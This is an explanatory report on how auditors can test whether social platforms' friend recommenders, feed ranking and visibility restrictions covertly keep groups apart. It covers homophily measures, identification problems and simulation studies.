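# Auditing whether platform algorithms covertly shape who meets whom

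## What platforms control about who meets whom, and what counts as covert shaping

Social platforms such as Facebook, LinkedIn and X suggest accounts to connect with, order the posts in a feed, and limit how widely some accounts and posts circulate. These choices affect who comes across whom, and therefore which friendships, professional contacts and audiences form. An algorithm audit is a structured test of such a system, usually by outside researchers, journalists or regulators. Auditors choose a question, collect the system's output under known conditions, and compare it with what they would expect if a given claim about the system were true. The claim at issue here is that a platform deliberately keeps groups of people apart without disclosing it.

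Testing whether a platform covertly shapes who meets whom is difficult because groups on a social network are nearly always somewhat separate anyway. People tend to have links with others who resemble them, which sociologists call homophily, and this happens in schools and workplaces with no software involved. A tie is a recorded link between two accounts, such as a friendship, a connection or a follow. It depends on choice (whether a person accepts someone) and on opportunity (whether the two ever come across each other). Platforms have limited influence over choice but a great deal over opportunity, because they control exposure, which is what or whom a user sees on the platform, whether or not the user responds.

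### From candidate to tie

Suppose Ana and Ben belong to different political or religious groups, have never met, and share one contact, Carla. A people recommender, such as "People You May Know" or "Who to Follow", could introduce them. Facebook has too many users for its software to score every possible pair, so it starts by gathering a short list of candidates. According to Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system* (December 2024), these include friends of Ana's friends and members of groups she has joined.

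Ben qualifies as a suggestion for Ana because they both know Carla. Engineers rely on shared contacts because of triadic closure, in which two people who share a contact form a tie themselves. *Exploiting Direct and Indirect Information for Friend Suggestion in ZingMe* (2013) reports that more than half of new friendships on Facebook and on ZingMe, a Vietnamese network, were between people who already had a friend in common. The leading sites had been running suggestion panels since the late 2000s, so the panels themselves may account for part of that share. ZingMe's software sorted friends of friends by their number of shared contacts, dropped anyone below a set minimum, and stopped when the list reached a set length. Under such a rule, Ben could easily be left out because Carla is the only contact he shares with Ana. Ana would never know he had been left out, and no later step could add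 him back.

If Ben makes the list, the platform ranks him against the other candidates. On the gaming platform in *A Large-scale Friend Suggestion Architecture* (2022), this step cut about 1,000 candidates to about 100 suggestions. Meta ranks candidates by estimating how likely Ana is to send a request and how likely Ben is to accept it. Its signals include the proportion of friends the two have in common, the number of requests Ben has left pending, and whether Ben uploaded Ana's contact details.

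*Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026) describes how the Russian network VK trains a model for this step. VK logs every suggestion it shows, and the model learns from suggestions that led to a friendship as positive examples and from those the user ignored or hid as negative ones. The model therefore estimates the chance that Ana would add Ben if VK suggested him, and it has no examples of pairs VK never suggested to each other. In a two-week experiment on live traffic, adding the new model's score to the ranker raised friend additions from recommendations by 16%, so the order of a list can evidently change how many ties form. The experiment did not measure whether the additional ties crossed group lines.

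Whether Ana then notices Ben depends partly on whether she looks, but the platform chooses where to show him (in a sidebar, on a dedicated page or while she sets up her account) and how high to list him. Accepting him is more her own decision, and his where a friendship needs both, although the platform's choice of recommendation method also affects this. *Recommender systems in industrial contexts* (2012) describes a 2009 trial on Beehive, IBM's internal network, in which users accepted 59% of suggestions from the best method based on social relationships and 31% from a method that matched people by what they had written. However, the methods based on written content did better at suggesting people the user did not already know. A company that judges its recommender by total acceptances therefore has a reason to favour acquaintances over strangers, even if it has no view about which groups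 should mix.

Once the tie exists, it affects later suggestions. Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues (2022), in *Link recommendations*, describe a feedback loop in which accepted suggestions alter the network and the software computes the next suggestions from the altered network. Ben's friends now become candidates for Ana. If she had ignored the suggestion to connect with him, they would not have become candidates, and a system like VK's would have logged one more negative example.

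The chance that a suggestion produces a tie is a product of the chances at each step:

P(tie) = P(candidate) × P(shown, if a candidate) × P(noticed, if shown) × P(accepted, if noticed)

With invented values of 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, the result is 0.006, or six ties per thousand such pairs. Halving either the first factor, which the platform controls, or the last, which depends mostly on Ana and Ben, reduces this to three. A record of the ties that formed therefore cannot by itself show who caused a divide.

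### Feeds and visibility restrictions

Ana might also discover Ben without the platform suggesting him, by reading a post of his that Carla shared. Feed ranking determines whether she sees that post, and it also narrows the candidates in stages. *Connected Content Retriever* (Gupta, 2026) reports that LinkedIn reduces an index of more than a billion items to tens of thousands from a member's own network, then sends a few hundred of those to the final ranking. Content from that network makes up over 70% of what members see. On Facebook, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a light model picks roughly 500 posts and heavier models then rank them, while a separate system handles suggested posts from sources the user may not follow. Existing ties therefore determine much of the exposure that could lead to new ones.

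X's feed is more directly connected to tie formation. According to the description X (2026) released in May, the feed scores each post by a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities of actions a reader might take, Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ). These actions include liking, replying, clicking on the author's profile and following the author. Blocking and reporting carry negative weights. The more weight X places on a predicted follow, the more its feed works as a second people recommender.

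There is experimental evidence that feeds change whom people follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid US users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, 11.7% of those assigned to the algorithmic feed followed a conservative account at the end, against 8.0% of those kept on the chronological feed. Switching people from the algorithmic to the chronological feed produced no comparable drop, which suggests that people keep following accounts the algorithm led them to, even after it is turned off. The estimated effect for the first group is based on about 550 people and is imprecise (0.5 to 7.0 percentage points), and X has since changed its ranking model.

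The remaining control is visibility restriction, which limits how widely an account or post circulates. It is called a shadow ban when the platform does not tell the user. Leerssen (2023), in *An end to shadow banning?*, separates delisting, which removes an item from a feature such as search, from demotion, which only moves it down. Twitter's 2018 denial of shadow banning used a definition too narrow to cover demotion. If X demotes Ben's posts, Ana is less likely to come across him, even if the accounts X suggests to her stay the same. Leerssen adds that a platform could in theory hide an item from certain demographic groups and not from others. That would keep two groups apart far more precisely than a general demotion would.

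Users are poor judges of whether this has happened to them. On one Reddit forum, a program checks whether the person posting is under a shadow ban. *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari, 2023) counted 94,173 such checks over a decade, of which 96.6% found no ban. Some of these users may only have been curious, and the program tests for complete bans, not demotion, so the figure does not show that suspicions about demotion are equally mistaken. It does show that a fall in replies proves little. Leerssen lists other causes, including a less interested audience, stronger competition from other posters and a general change to the ranking.

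### Measuring a divide

Auditors need a number for how separate two groups are, and a common one is the E-I index. It takes the ties across groups (E, for external), subtracts the ties within groups (I, for internal), and divides by all ties:

E-I = (E − I) / (E + I)

The index runs from −1, where every tie stays within a group, to +1, where every tie crosses between groups. If Ana has ten ties, seven within her group and three outside, her index is (3 − 7) / 10 = −0.4. Whether that is low depends on who else is on the platform. If there were two groups of equal size and ties formed at random, her expected index would be near 0. If her own group made up 90% of all users, random ties would give about −0.8, and −0.4 would mean she had unusually many ties to the minority.

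The same calculation works for a whole platform or for a single ego network, meaning one account, the accounts around it and the ties among them. Ana's ego network shows more than her index does, including whether her three contacts from outside the group know any of the other seven or are each connected to the network only through her. A recommender that looks for shared contacts also uses those cross-links to find new people to suggest to her.

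### Three explanations for the same divide

If an audit finds very few ties between two groups on a platform, people's own choices may be the whole explanation. Members of each group may prefer their own kind when they accept requests, and they also bring contacts they made in segregated neighbourhoods, schools and congregations. Those existing contacts are strictly a matter of opportunity, but the platform did not create that opportunity. Uploaded address books feed these contacts directly into the recommender.

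By-product separation is a divide that a recommender causes while pursuing another goal, such as getting suggestions accepted. If Ana's friends mostly come from her own group, so will their friends, and suggestions based on shared contacts will mostly come from that group too. If people in her position have tended to ignore suggestions from the other group, a model trained on that history will rank such suggestions lower. Neither effect requires the software to know who belongs to which group. Ferrara and colleagues simulated five recommenders that used only the pattern of links, and these still changed the share of ties within groups, raising it in some starting networks and lowering it in others. Similarly, VK's model predicted acceptance better with account identities and the friendship graph alone than with age, gender and number of friends alone. A recommender can therefore still separate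 people along the lines of a sensitive field after that field is deleted from the data.

Engineered isolation is separation that the platform's operator intends and does not disclose. The operator could remove members of one group from the other's candidate lists, lower their scores, or restrict their posts for one audience only. None of this would require new technology. *Beyond Personalization* (2019) distinguishes people recommenders designed only to increase connections from those designed to meet a target for the network as a whole, independently of how individual users fare. Such a target can be benign, such as drawing isolated newcomers into the network, but an operator could also set a hidden target of fewer ties between two communities.

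These explanations can all be true of one platform at once. Homophily may create a divide that the recommender widens, and an operator could add to it. Showing that people prefer their own group therefore doesn't rule out that the platform contributes to the divide. If an auditor shows that the recommender widens it, they still need separate evidence that anybody wanted it to.

### What "covert" adds

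The word "covert" refers to an undisclosed purpose, not an undisclosed formula. Many ranking formulas are at least partly secret, often for ordinary reasons such as competition and spam prevention. VK could have kept its whole method secret and still have aimed only to increase friendships. An operator could also publish its formula, including every weight, without explaining why it chose those weights. A heavy penalty on candidates with few shared contacts looks like routine engineering, and it might be, but the operator might also have chosen it because it falls mainly on ties between two particular communities.

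Transparency rules and tools mostly disclose formulas and actions rather than motives. Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommenders, including the most significant criteria. A platform could list "shared contacts" and "predicted acceptance" whatever its motive. In August 2026 X released code that affects visibility in its main feed and began testing a tool that shows users the labels on their accounts and posts (Social Media Today, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, 2026). A month later it began notifying users when local laws had reduced their posts' visibility (Washenko, *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility*, 2026). These notices give the legal ground for a restriction, while a label alone reveals the restriction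 but not necessarily the motive.

Engineered isolation must be both intentional and secret. A platform that announces that it will not suggest adult strangers to children separates two groups on purpose, but openly, so it does not qualify. A harder case arises when a company's analysts discover that its recommender is driving two communities apart, and its managers leave it running because it performs well. By the definitions here, this is still by-product separation because the managers were pursuing something else, though their knowledge makes them more responsible for it. Evidence that a company knew about a divide is therefore not enough to show that it intended one.

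### What outsiders can see

Ties are often public, as in many follower lists, and researchers can collect them in bulk where the platform permits it. A suggestion appears on one person's screen and is gone when the page reloads. If she ignores it, the only lasting record is probably in the platform's own logs, like those VK uses for training. Companies seldom let outsiders see these logs.

Data on ties don't show how many people the platform suggested. Ana's three ties outside her group could equally have come from four suggestions or from sixty. If there were only four, she was very open to the other group and the platform rarely introduced her to its members. In the 2023 study of X, data on exposure were much harder to collect than data on ties. Gauthier and colleagues obtained the follow lists of 2,387 participants, with their permission, by gathering public data. To learn what participants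 saw, the researchers had to ask them to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed, and 599 people ran it at the end of the study. The saved files show which posts were on the page, but not which ones a participant noticed.

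## Why the finished network cannot show what caused a divide

Data on ties leave out the suggestions that did not lead to a tie, so users who prefer their own group can produce exactly the same data as a platform that mostly shows people their own group. Statisticians call this an identification problem. When two or more explanations predict the same data, collecting more data of the same kind cannot distinguish between them.

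### One formula and three worlds

The steps from candidate to tie reduce to two things: whom the platform shows, and how often a tie follows. Let p be the share of the people a user sees who come from the user's own group. Let a_in be the rate at which seeing someone from that group leads to a tie, and a_out the same rate for people outside it. Both rates cover noticing as well as accepting. The share of new ties that stay within the group, S, is

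S = (p × a_in) / (p × a_in + (1 − p) × a_out)

and the E-I index is 1 − 2S.

Three invented platforms, called Worlds 1 to 3, each have two groups of users of equal size. In World 1, the platform shows people from both groups equally often, but users accept 30% of suggestions from their own group and 10% from the other. In World 2, users have no preference and accept 20% of all suggestions, but 75% of the people they see belong to their own group. World 3 has the same user preferences as World 1, but its recommender is trained on World 1's ties. Because 75% of those ties were within groups, the recommender draws 75% of its suggestions from the user's own group.

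| | In-group share of people shown | Acceptance, in-group / out-group | Ties per 1,000 suggestions, in-group / out-group | In-group share of ties | E-I index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 50% | 30% / 10% | 150 / 50 | 75% | −0.5 |
| World 2 | 75% | 20% / 20% | 150 / 50 | 75% | −0.5 |
| World 3 | 75% | 30% / 10% | 225 / 25 | 90% | −0.8 |

Worlds 1 and 2 end with the same divide and the same number of ties, although users cause all of the divide in one and none of it in the other. In World 3, the divide deepens without anyone at the company intending it. Total ties also rise from 200 to 250 per thousand suggestions, so a team that judges its recommender by how many suggestions users accept would see only an improvement.

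Rewriting the formula in terms of odds makes the difficulty plainer:

S / (1 − S) = [p / (1 − p)] × [a_in / a_out]

The odds that a tie is in-group equal the odds that a person shown is in-group, multiplied by the ratio of the in-group acceptance rate to the out-group acceptance rate. World 1 gives 1 × 3, World 2 gives 3 × 1 and World 3 gives 3 × 3. The auditor sees only the product. A product of 3 could also come from a platform that shows 90% in-group candidates to users who are three times as likely to accept outsiders (9 × 1/3), so the auditor can't even tell from the finished network whether people prefer their own group.

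Even someone who knew both factors could not infer a motive from them, because an operator who wanted to keep the groups apart could set the in-group share to 75% by hand and get exactly the same ties as in World 3.

### Correcting for group size

Sociologists met a version of this problem long before there were people recommenders. Their usual starting point is a distinction from McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001), in *Birds of a Feather*, a widely used review of research on homophily. Baseline homophily is the amount of in-group association that random mixing would produce, given the sizes of the groups. Inbreeding homophily is anything above that. If a group makes up a share w of the population and a share H of its members' ties are in-group, a standard index, which the sociologist James Coleman proposed in 1958, is

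IH = (H − w) / (1 − w)

The index is 0 when a group's ties match population shares and 1 when the group has no outside ties. In one American high school, white students made up 51% of the population and 85% of their friends were white, which gives an index of 0.69. Black students made up 38% and 85% of their friends were Black, which gives 0.76.

The index corrects for group size, so a large majority no longer looks clannish merely because it is large. However, it does not separate preference from exposure, so Worlds 1 and 2 both score 0.5. The term "inbreeding" is misleading here because it suggests that the group causes the excess of ties within it, when that excess may come entirely from who happened to be nearby.

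*Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network* (Kossinets and Watts, 2009) makes a distinction closer to what an auditor needs, between choice homophily, which comes from individual preference, and induced homophily, which comes from the limited mix of people someone has the opportunity to meet. If most teachers in a school are women, its teachers will mostly befriend women even if none of them cares about a colleague's gender. Inbreeding homophily includes both types. Separating them requires either information about who had the chance to meet whom or assumptions in place of that information.

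### Inferring preferences from school friendships

Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2007), in *An Economic Model of Friendship*, relied on assumptions. They used friendships that students in 84 American schools reported to the national Add Health survey in the mid-1990s. Students in small racial minorities had about six friends each, while those in groups that made up nearly the whole school had more than eight. Almost all groups had more in-group friends than their share of the school would predict, and the excess was largest in mid-sized groups.

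Their model works like a party. Students arrive without friends, meet others at random, pay a cost for each unit of time they stay, and leave when another friend is no longer worth the cost. A student with s friends of the same race and d of other races gets a benefit of

U = (s + γd)^α

where γ is the value of a different-race friend relative to a same-race one, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, makes each extra friend worth a little less than the last. A γ of 1 means no preference. Meetings can be biased too. If a group makes up a share m of the people at the party, the share of its members' meetings that are with each other is

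q = m^(1/β)

A β of 1 means that people meet members of each group in proportion to the group's share of the party. With a β of 7, members of a group that makes up half the party would have over 90% of their meetings with one another.

Biased preferences and biased meetings affect friendships differently. If students valued all friends equally, the mix of people at the party would not affect how long they stayed, and students in every group would end up with the same number of friends. If students prefer friends of their own race, members of large groups stay longer because they meet more people they value, which produces the gap between six friends and eight. Preference alone cannot explain why nearly every group has an excess of in-group friends. If people met in proportion to who was present, an excess in one group would require a shortfall in another, so the model must also include biased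 meetings.

*Identifying the roles of race-based choice and chance* (Currarini, Jackson and Pin, 2010) lets both the meeting bias and the preference bias differ by race. An earlier version, *Identifying Sources of Racial Homophily in High School Friendship Networks* (Currarini, Jackson and Pin, 2009), applied the same model to the same survey. The two versions gave identical estimates of the meeting bias but different estimates of the preference bias.

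| Group | Value of a different-race friend (γ), 2009 draft | Value of a different-race friend (γ), 2010 version | Meeting bias (β), both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.75 | 0.90 | 7 |
| Black | 0.85 | 0.55 | 7.5 |
| Hispanic | 0.85 | 0.65 | 2.5 |
| White | 0.65 | 0.75 | 1 |

Between the draft and the published version, Black students went from having one of the two weakest preferences for their own race to having the strongest. The published version weights schools by size when fitting the preference parameters, and the draft did not. A finding about a group's preferences that can reverse between drafts should probably not be used for much. The meeting estimates are not entirely firm either. In the draft, leaving out groups that made up less than 6% of their school lowered the figure for Asian students from 7 to 4.5.

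Using the method on a platform raises a deeper problem, because the model assumes that nobody turns anyone down. More friends are always better in the model, so students accept everyone they meet, and their preferences affect only how long they stay. The model therefore sets a_in equal to a_out in the formula above and treats the in-group share of ties as the in-group share of meetings. It would return a meeting bias of about 2.4 for both World 1 and World 2. That is right for World 2 but wrong for World 1, where the platform shows the two equal-sized groups equally often.

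Currarini and colleagues acknowledge that their meeting bias may include some choice, since students decide which clubs and parties to go to, and that they may therefore have underestimated preferences. The 2007 paper also describes a rival explanation in which preferences play no part. If members of larger groups meet people faster, perhaps because they face fewer language barriers, they will have more friends even if no one cares about race. Telling the two explanations apart would require data on who met whom, which the survey did not collect.

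School size shows how much can depend on this gap. Both versions find a larger overall meeting bias in schools with more than 1,000 students, which the economists suggest may come from academic tracking and specialised clubs. *Interracial Friendship* (2013) finds fewer interracial friendships in larger schools, using data on 4,745 students, but its explanation is based on choice. Its simulations assume that people want friends who are like them in several ways, including race. A student in a small school may have to compromise on some of these, while a large school offers more chances of finding someone who matches on all of them. By that reasoning, a platform could become more divided just by growing, even if its recommender and what its users want stayed the same.

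### How small preferences accumulate

Kossinets and Watts had better data, because they could observe some of the opportunities as well as the ties. They studied an academic year of email, more than seven million messages, from 30,396 students, faculty and staff at a large American university, and matched the logs to personal records and class registrations. They counted two people as tied if each had written to the other within the past 60 days. They also scored every pair from 0 to 6 for similarity, with one point each for matching on gender, age, status, field, year and whether they came from the United States.

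Kossinets and Watts found that similarity had much less effect on new ties among pairs who already shared a group or a mutual contact. Across all pairs, each extra point of similarity multiplied the odds of a new tie by 1.89. Over six points this compounds to a factor of about 50, which looks like a very strong preference for similar people. Among pairs who shared a group, the multiplier was 1.03, which is almost no effect. The study counted two people as sharing a group if they had received at least 140 of the same bulk emails in a semester. Among pairs with a mutual contact, the multiplier was 1.26, which compounds to a factor of about four over six points. The drop within groups wasn't due to everyone in a group being alike, since pairs who shared a group varied in similarity at least as much as other pairs did.

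Preference may still have mattered, because people may join groups in order to meet others like themselves. So the researchers also looked at who came to share a group. Each point of similarity multiplied a pair's odds of sharing a group in the spring by 2.60 if they had shared none in the autumn, and by 1.26 if they had already shared one. Similar people do end up in the same groups, but partly because of the groups they were in before. The data could not show whether a student took a class for the people in it or because a degree required it.

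Choice and opportunity therefore reinforce each other. When two similar people become friends, each gains a mutual contact with the other's friends, who are probably similar too. Kossinets and Watts speculate, but did not test, that even a weak preference could produce a strong pattern over many rounds. The odds formula can illustrate this under the crude assumption that each round of exposure has the same mix as the last round's ties. If users are only 1.2 times as likely to accept someone from their own group, and exposure starts out even, 55% of ties are in-group after one round, 71% after five and 86% after ten.

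This calculation leaves out factors that limit divides in real networks. Kossinets and Watts point to the small number of ties that form between distant parts of a network, and to jobs that make people write to colleagues regardless of similarity. Their data also lacked race and economic status, on which preferences may well be stronger. Still, the size of a divide is evidently a poor guide to the strength of its cause. An auditor who finds 86% in-group ties can't infer that users are strongly prejudiced, or that someone at the company must have intervened. Researchers can study such feedback under less crude assumptions by simulating recommenders.

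### Choice models and the options nobody recorded

Network researchers often estimate preferences with a discrete-choice model, a method economists developed to study decisions such as which car to buy or how to get to work. Overgoor, Benson and Ugander (2018), in *Choosing to Grow a Graph*, showed that many existing theories of how networks grow can be written this way. Each new tie is a choice that person i makes of person j from a set of options C. The chance of choosing j is

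P(j) = exp(u_j) / Σ exp(u_k), summed over every k in C

where u_j is j's appeal to i. To measure homophily, the analyst adds a term h to the appeal of anyone in i's own group. The quantity e^h then says how many times as likely i is to choose a given member of that group as a given outsider, other things being equal. It plays the same role as the ratio a_in / a_out.

The difficulty lies in C, the set of options, which the standard homophily model takes to be everyone in the network. On a large platform, that includes millions of people the user has never come across. Suppose an auditor fits this model to the three worlds. The groups are equal in size, so World 1's 75% in-group ties correctly give e^h = 3. World 2 also gives 3, though its users have no preference and the true value is 1. World 3 gives 9, and the auditor would conclude that users had become three times as choosy when only the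 recommender had changed.

Overgoor and colleagues point out that a model that limits the options to friends of friends makes the same predictions as one that includes everyone but gives people who aren't friends of friends an appeal of minus infinity. This equivalence explains why the error is hard to detect. If a platform secretly removes Ben from Ana's candidates, the predictions are the same as if Ana found Ben infinitely unappealing.

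They also show that assuming the wrong set of options can badly mislead. They generated networks of 20,000 nodes in which half the ties came from a random pick among friends of friends and the rest from a random pick among everyone. The simulation included no preference for popular people. They then fitted a model that allowed for such a preference but treated everyone as an option, and it attributed 45% of the ties to that preference. Friends of friends tend to be well connected, so restricting people's options to them looks like a preference for popular people.

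This mistake can be caught. When Overgoor and colleagues also fitted a model with the right options, it matched the data far better. But they knew the order in which ties had formed, which is enough to reconstruct who was a friend of a friend at each moment. A recommender's list cannot be reconstructed this way. Without the order of events, it is doubtful that even the friend-of-a-friend mistake could be caught, since, as they note, different processes can produce networks with indistinguishable properties.

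*Mixed Logit Models and Network Formation* (2020) separates the process that presents someone with a choice from the choice itself, and makes no general claims about that process. This is reasonable for a study of preferences, but an audit of a platform is mostly about how the choice arose. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) shows that in the extreme case, where a person has only one option, the choice reveals nothing about what they prefer. It proposes an estimation method that does not require the analyst to observe the options.

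Recording the options doesn't fully solve the problem either if the platform tailored them to the user. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, illustrate this with an example of people choosing pets. A quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a dog a quarter of the time, and the rest are dog people, who choose one three-quarters of the time. Nobody wants a fish. On average, 62.5% would choose a dog whether or not a fish was on offer. But cat people usually see only a cat and a dog, while dog people usually see a fish as well. In the resulting data, people choose the dog 50% of the time when there is no fish and 70% of the time when there is one. The fish appears to make dogs more attractive only because dog people are more likely to be shown it.

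Tomlinson and colleagues prove that if the options can depend on the chooser, a population with perfectly stable preferences can generate any pattern of choices. They also found signs of this distortion in real hotel bookings on the travel site Expedia. Price seemed to matter more than it probably does, because many users saw hotels that already suited them and then picked the cheapest.

Something similar would happen on a social platform. Suppose half the users would accept 30% of suggestions from the other group and half would accept 5%, for an average of 17.5%. If the recommender learns to show people from the other group only to the more open half, its logs will show an acceptance rate of 30%. An auditor using those logs would overestimate how open users are, and might blame the platform for too much of the divide.

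### Data that would identify the cause

Exposure records that include ignored suggestions would distinguish World 1 from World 2. In both worlds, users ignore 800 of every 1,000 suggestions. The ignored suggestions include 450 people from the other group in World 1 and 200 in World 2. VK's training logs contain this kind of data.

Records of suggestions miss ties that start elsewhere. If two classmates find each other by searching by name, the platform never suggested the tie, and an auditor who counts only suggestions would wrongly leave their school out of the explanation. Auditors also have to correct for suggestions being tailored to each user. One method that Tomlinson and colleagues adapt gives more weight to choices from menus that the chooser was unlikely to see, which requires knowing the user characteristics that the recommender relied on. Another adds user characteristics to the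 choice model, and works only if these capture the relevant differences in taste. Outsiders will seldom have either set of characteristics, particularly when a recommender works from the whole friendship graph.

These corrections are unnecessary when the platform randomly varies whom it shows to users. If a lottery decides whether Ana sees Ben, her tastes no longer affect whether she sees him. A gap between in-group and out-group acceptance among the people the lottery selects then reflects how users respond to each group.

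Where no one has run a lottery, economists look for something that changed people's options without changing their preferences. A new recommender that went live on a known date may qualify, because a population's tastes rarely change overnight. The auditor should then look at new ties and not at the whole network, where the change could easily be small enough to mistake for ordinary drift. Suppose users had 100 ties each when a platform moved from World 1 to World 3, and have added 20 since. If the in-group share was 75% among the old ties and is 90% among the new ones, the share of all ties rises only to 77.5%, and the E-I index moves from −0.5 to −0.55.

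## Simulations of accidental and deliberate separation

Simulation is a natural way to study by-product separation because researchers who build a simulated platform know whom the software showed to each user, how the users decided, and what the programmer wanted. They can also run the same network with and without a recommender and attribute any difference to the recommender.

### When friends of friends bring groups together

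*On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation* (Abebe, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) considers a large random network in which people are more likely to have ties within their own group than outside it. It proves that triadic closure, which links two people who share a contact, makes such a network less segregated on average. The usual worry that recommenders relying on triadic closure deepen a divide is therefore only partly right.

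A small calculation shows why. Suppose there are two groups of equal size and 25% of everyone's ties cross between them. Reaching a friend of a friend takes two steps, and Ana ends up in the other group if exactly one of those steps crosses. If x is the share of ties that cross, the share of her friends' friends who belong to the other group is about

2x(1 − x)

which comes to 37.5%. Her friends' friends are still mostly from her own group, but less so than her friends are (62.5% against 75%). A platform that linked her to one of them at random would probably give her another in-group tie, yet if it did this for everyone, the in-group share across the network would fall.

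Whether this counts as integration depends on the alternative. If the platform suggested strangers at random from all its users, half would come from the other group, so suggesting friends of friends mixes the groups less than random suggestions would. Abebe and colleagues reached a more favourable result with a second model, in which newcomers join one at a time, pick some first contacts with a bias towards their own group, and then add contacts of those contacts. If three-quarters of first contacts are in-group and newcomers make no other ties, 25% of ties cross between two groups in the long run. If newcomers instead make half their ties through friends of friends, and reach three-quarters of these through in-group contacts, the share rises to 33%. The result is more favourable because this model compares friends of friends with biased first meetings, which produce fewer cross-group ties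 than random suggestions would.

Users' preferences can determine whether triadic closure increases or reduces segregation. In a 2020 model by Asikainen and colleagues, triadic closure amplified homophily. Abebe and colleagues traced the disagreement with their own results to one assumption in that model, that people prefer their own group even when choosing among friends of friends. When they kept that preference for strangers but removed it for friends of friends, triadic closure reduced segregation.

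In the example with Ana, suggesting friends of friends raises the in-group share only if users are more than 1.8 times as likely to accept someone from their own group. If they are three times as likely, as in World 1, 83% of the new ties would be in-group. Kossinets and Watts found that similarity still affected new ties among pairs with a mutual contact, but much less than among pairs in general, so real behaviour probably lies between the two assumptions.

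Platforms also favour friends of friends who share many contacts. In this example, same-group pairs average ten shared contacts for every six that mixed pairs have. Suppose the averages are exactly ten and six, and individual pairs vary as they would in a random network. If a recommender suggested only pairs with at least 12 shared contacts, about 94% of its suggestions would be in-group. ZingMe's software applied a minimum of this kind. Whether such a rule mixes or separates groups may depend on the minimum an engineer happens to choose.

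### Five recommenders and a thousand accounts

Ferrara and colleagues tested how much the starting network matters. They generated networks of 1,000 accounts, with 30% in a minority group and each account following about 30 others on average. Each group had a homophily setting between 0 and 1. At 0.5 its members had no preference, above 0.5 they favoured their own group, and below 0.5 the other group. Accounts that already had many followers attracted more new followers. The researchers varied both groups' settings in steps of 0.1 and generated four networks for each combination, 484 in all.

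They then ran their five recommenders. Three of these work outwards along chains of follows:

- Personalised PageRank takes random walks that keep restarting from the user's account, and suggests the account they visit most.
- A version of Twitter's "Who to Follow" uses similar walks to find the ten accounts closest to the user, and suggests accounts that those ten follow.
- Two-hops counts the two-step paths from the user to each candidate.

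The other two suggest accounts in a similar network position to the user's. Common-followed suggests accounts that follow many of the same people as the user. Node2Vec converts each account's surroundings in the network into a list of numbers and suggests the account whose list is most similar to the user's.

In each of 30 rounds, every account followed its top suggestion and dropped one of its existing follows at random. The researchers tracked the share of each group's follows that stayed within the group.

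| Starting preferences | Personalised PageRank, Who to Follow, two-hops | Common-followed, Node2Vec |
|---|---|---|
| One group favours itself (0.8), the other favours outsiders (0.2) | In-group share rises in the group that favours itself | The two groups' in-group shares move closer together |
| Both favour outsiders (0.2) | Minority's in-group share mostly rises | Majority's in-group share overtakes the minority's |
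| Both favour themselves equally (0.8) | Both groups' follows shift towards the majority | Minority's in-group share slowly rises |
| Both favour themselves, the minority more (0.9 against 0.7) | Minority's in-group share can rise | Minority's in-group share rises |

None of the five algorithms added in-group ties in every starting network. In networks where both groups began with a preference for their own members, Common-followed and Node2Vec kept adding ties within the minority, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of what happened to the majority's in-group share.

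The three recommenders that follow chains were sensitive to small differences in the settings. With both settings at 0.8, they directed people towards the majority, but with 0.7 for the majority and 0.9 for the minority, they could add ties within the minority instead. The code was identical in both cases and had no data on groups, but an auditor who saw either pattern on a real platform might suspect that someone had favoured a group.

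Different measures can also move in opposite directions. When both groups favoured outsiders, the same three recommenders raised the minority's in-group share but reduced its visibility, defined as its share of the top 10% of accounts by network importance. Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2022), in *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, similarly found that a minority whose members favour outsiders ends up underexposed. In their simulations, the minority's homophily affected how fast the disparity grew, and the minority's relative size affected how large the disparity became.

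Ferrara and colleagues assumed that every user accepts the top suggestion, and cited earlier simulations in which the rule for accepting suggestions made little difference. This may not hold generally, because Abebe and colleagues found in their analysis that a strong enough preference among friends of friends reverses the effect of suggesting them.

### When opinions change along with ties

In other simulations, people's opinions move towards those of their contacts. The literature review *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions* singles out Cinus and colleagues (2022) for studying suggested contacts, since most such research studies the ranking of posts. Cinus and colleagues found that people recommenders can significantly strengthen echo chambers, in which like-minded people mostly hear from one another, but only if the network already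 has considerable homophily. If the network already contains echo chambers, the recommender has a negligible further effect. Both findings held under two very different models of how people form opinions. The second finding is a problem for auditors because a recommender that helped to create echo chambers years ago could show no effect in a test today.

Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021), in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, showed that polarisation can arise in a model without the assumption, made in many others, that people seek out those who agree with them. Their recommender ignored opinions and favoured pairs with many shared contacts. It produced tight clusters that could sustain different opinions, which they call "inadvertent echo chambers". Connecting people with few shared contacts moderated opinions, even when some users reacted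 to the other side by moving further away from it.

*Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues, 2026) compares the two mechanisms in one model. The recommender gives similarity of opinion a weight of ρ and shared contacts a weight of 1 − ρ. In each round, every user gains a suggested tie and drops an old one at random, and then all users adjust their opinions. The researchers chose settings under which random suggestions would lead a connected network to consensus, so any lasting split came from the recommender.

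Either mechanism could split the network if the recommender relied on it strongly enough, though matching by shared contacts had to be stronger to do so. Matching by opinion produced two camps of roughly equal size with no ties between them, while matching by shared contacts produced one large group and many small ones. *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026) reports similar fragmentation into small pieces when people look for like-minded contacts only among friends of friends. When suggestions depended heavily on opinion, a weak preference for shared contacts kept the network in one piece, which fits Abebe and colleagues' finding that triadic closure can counteract homophily.

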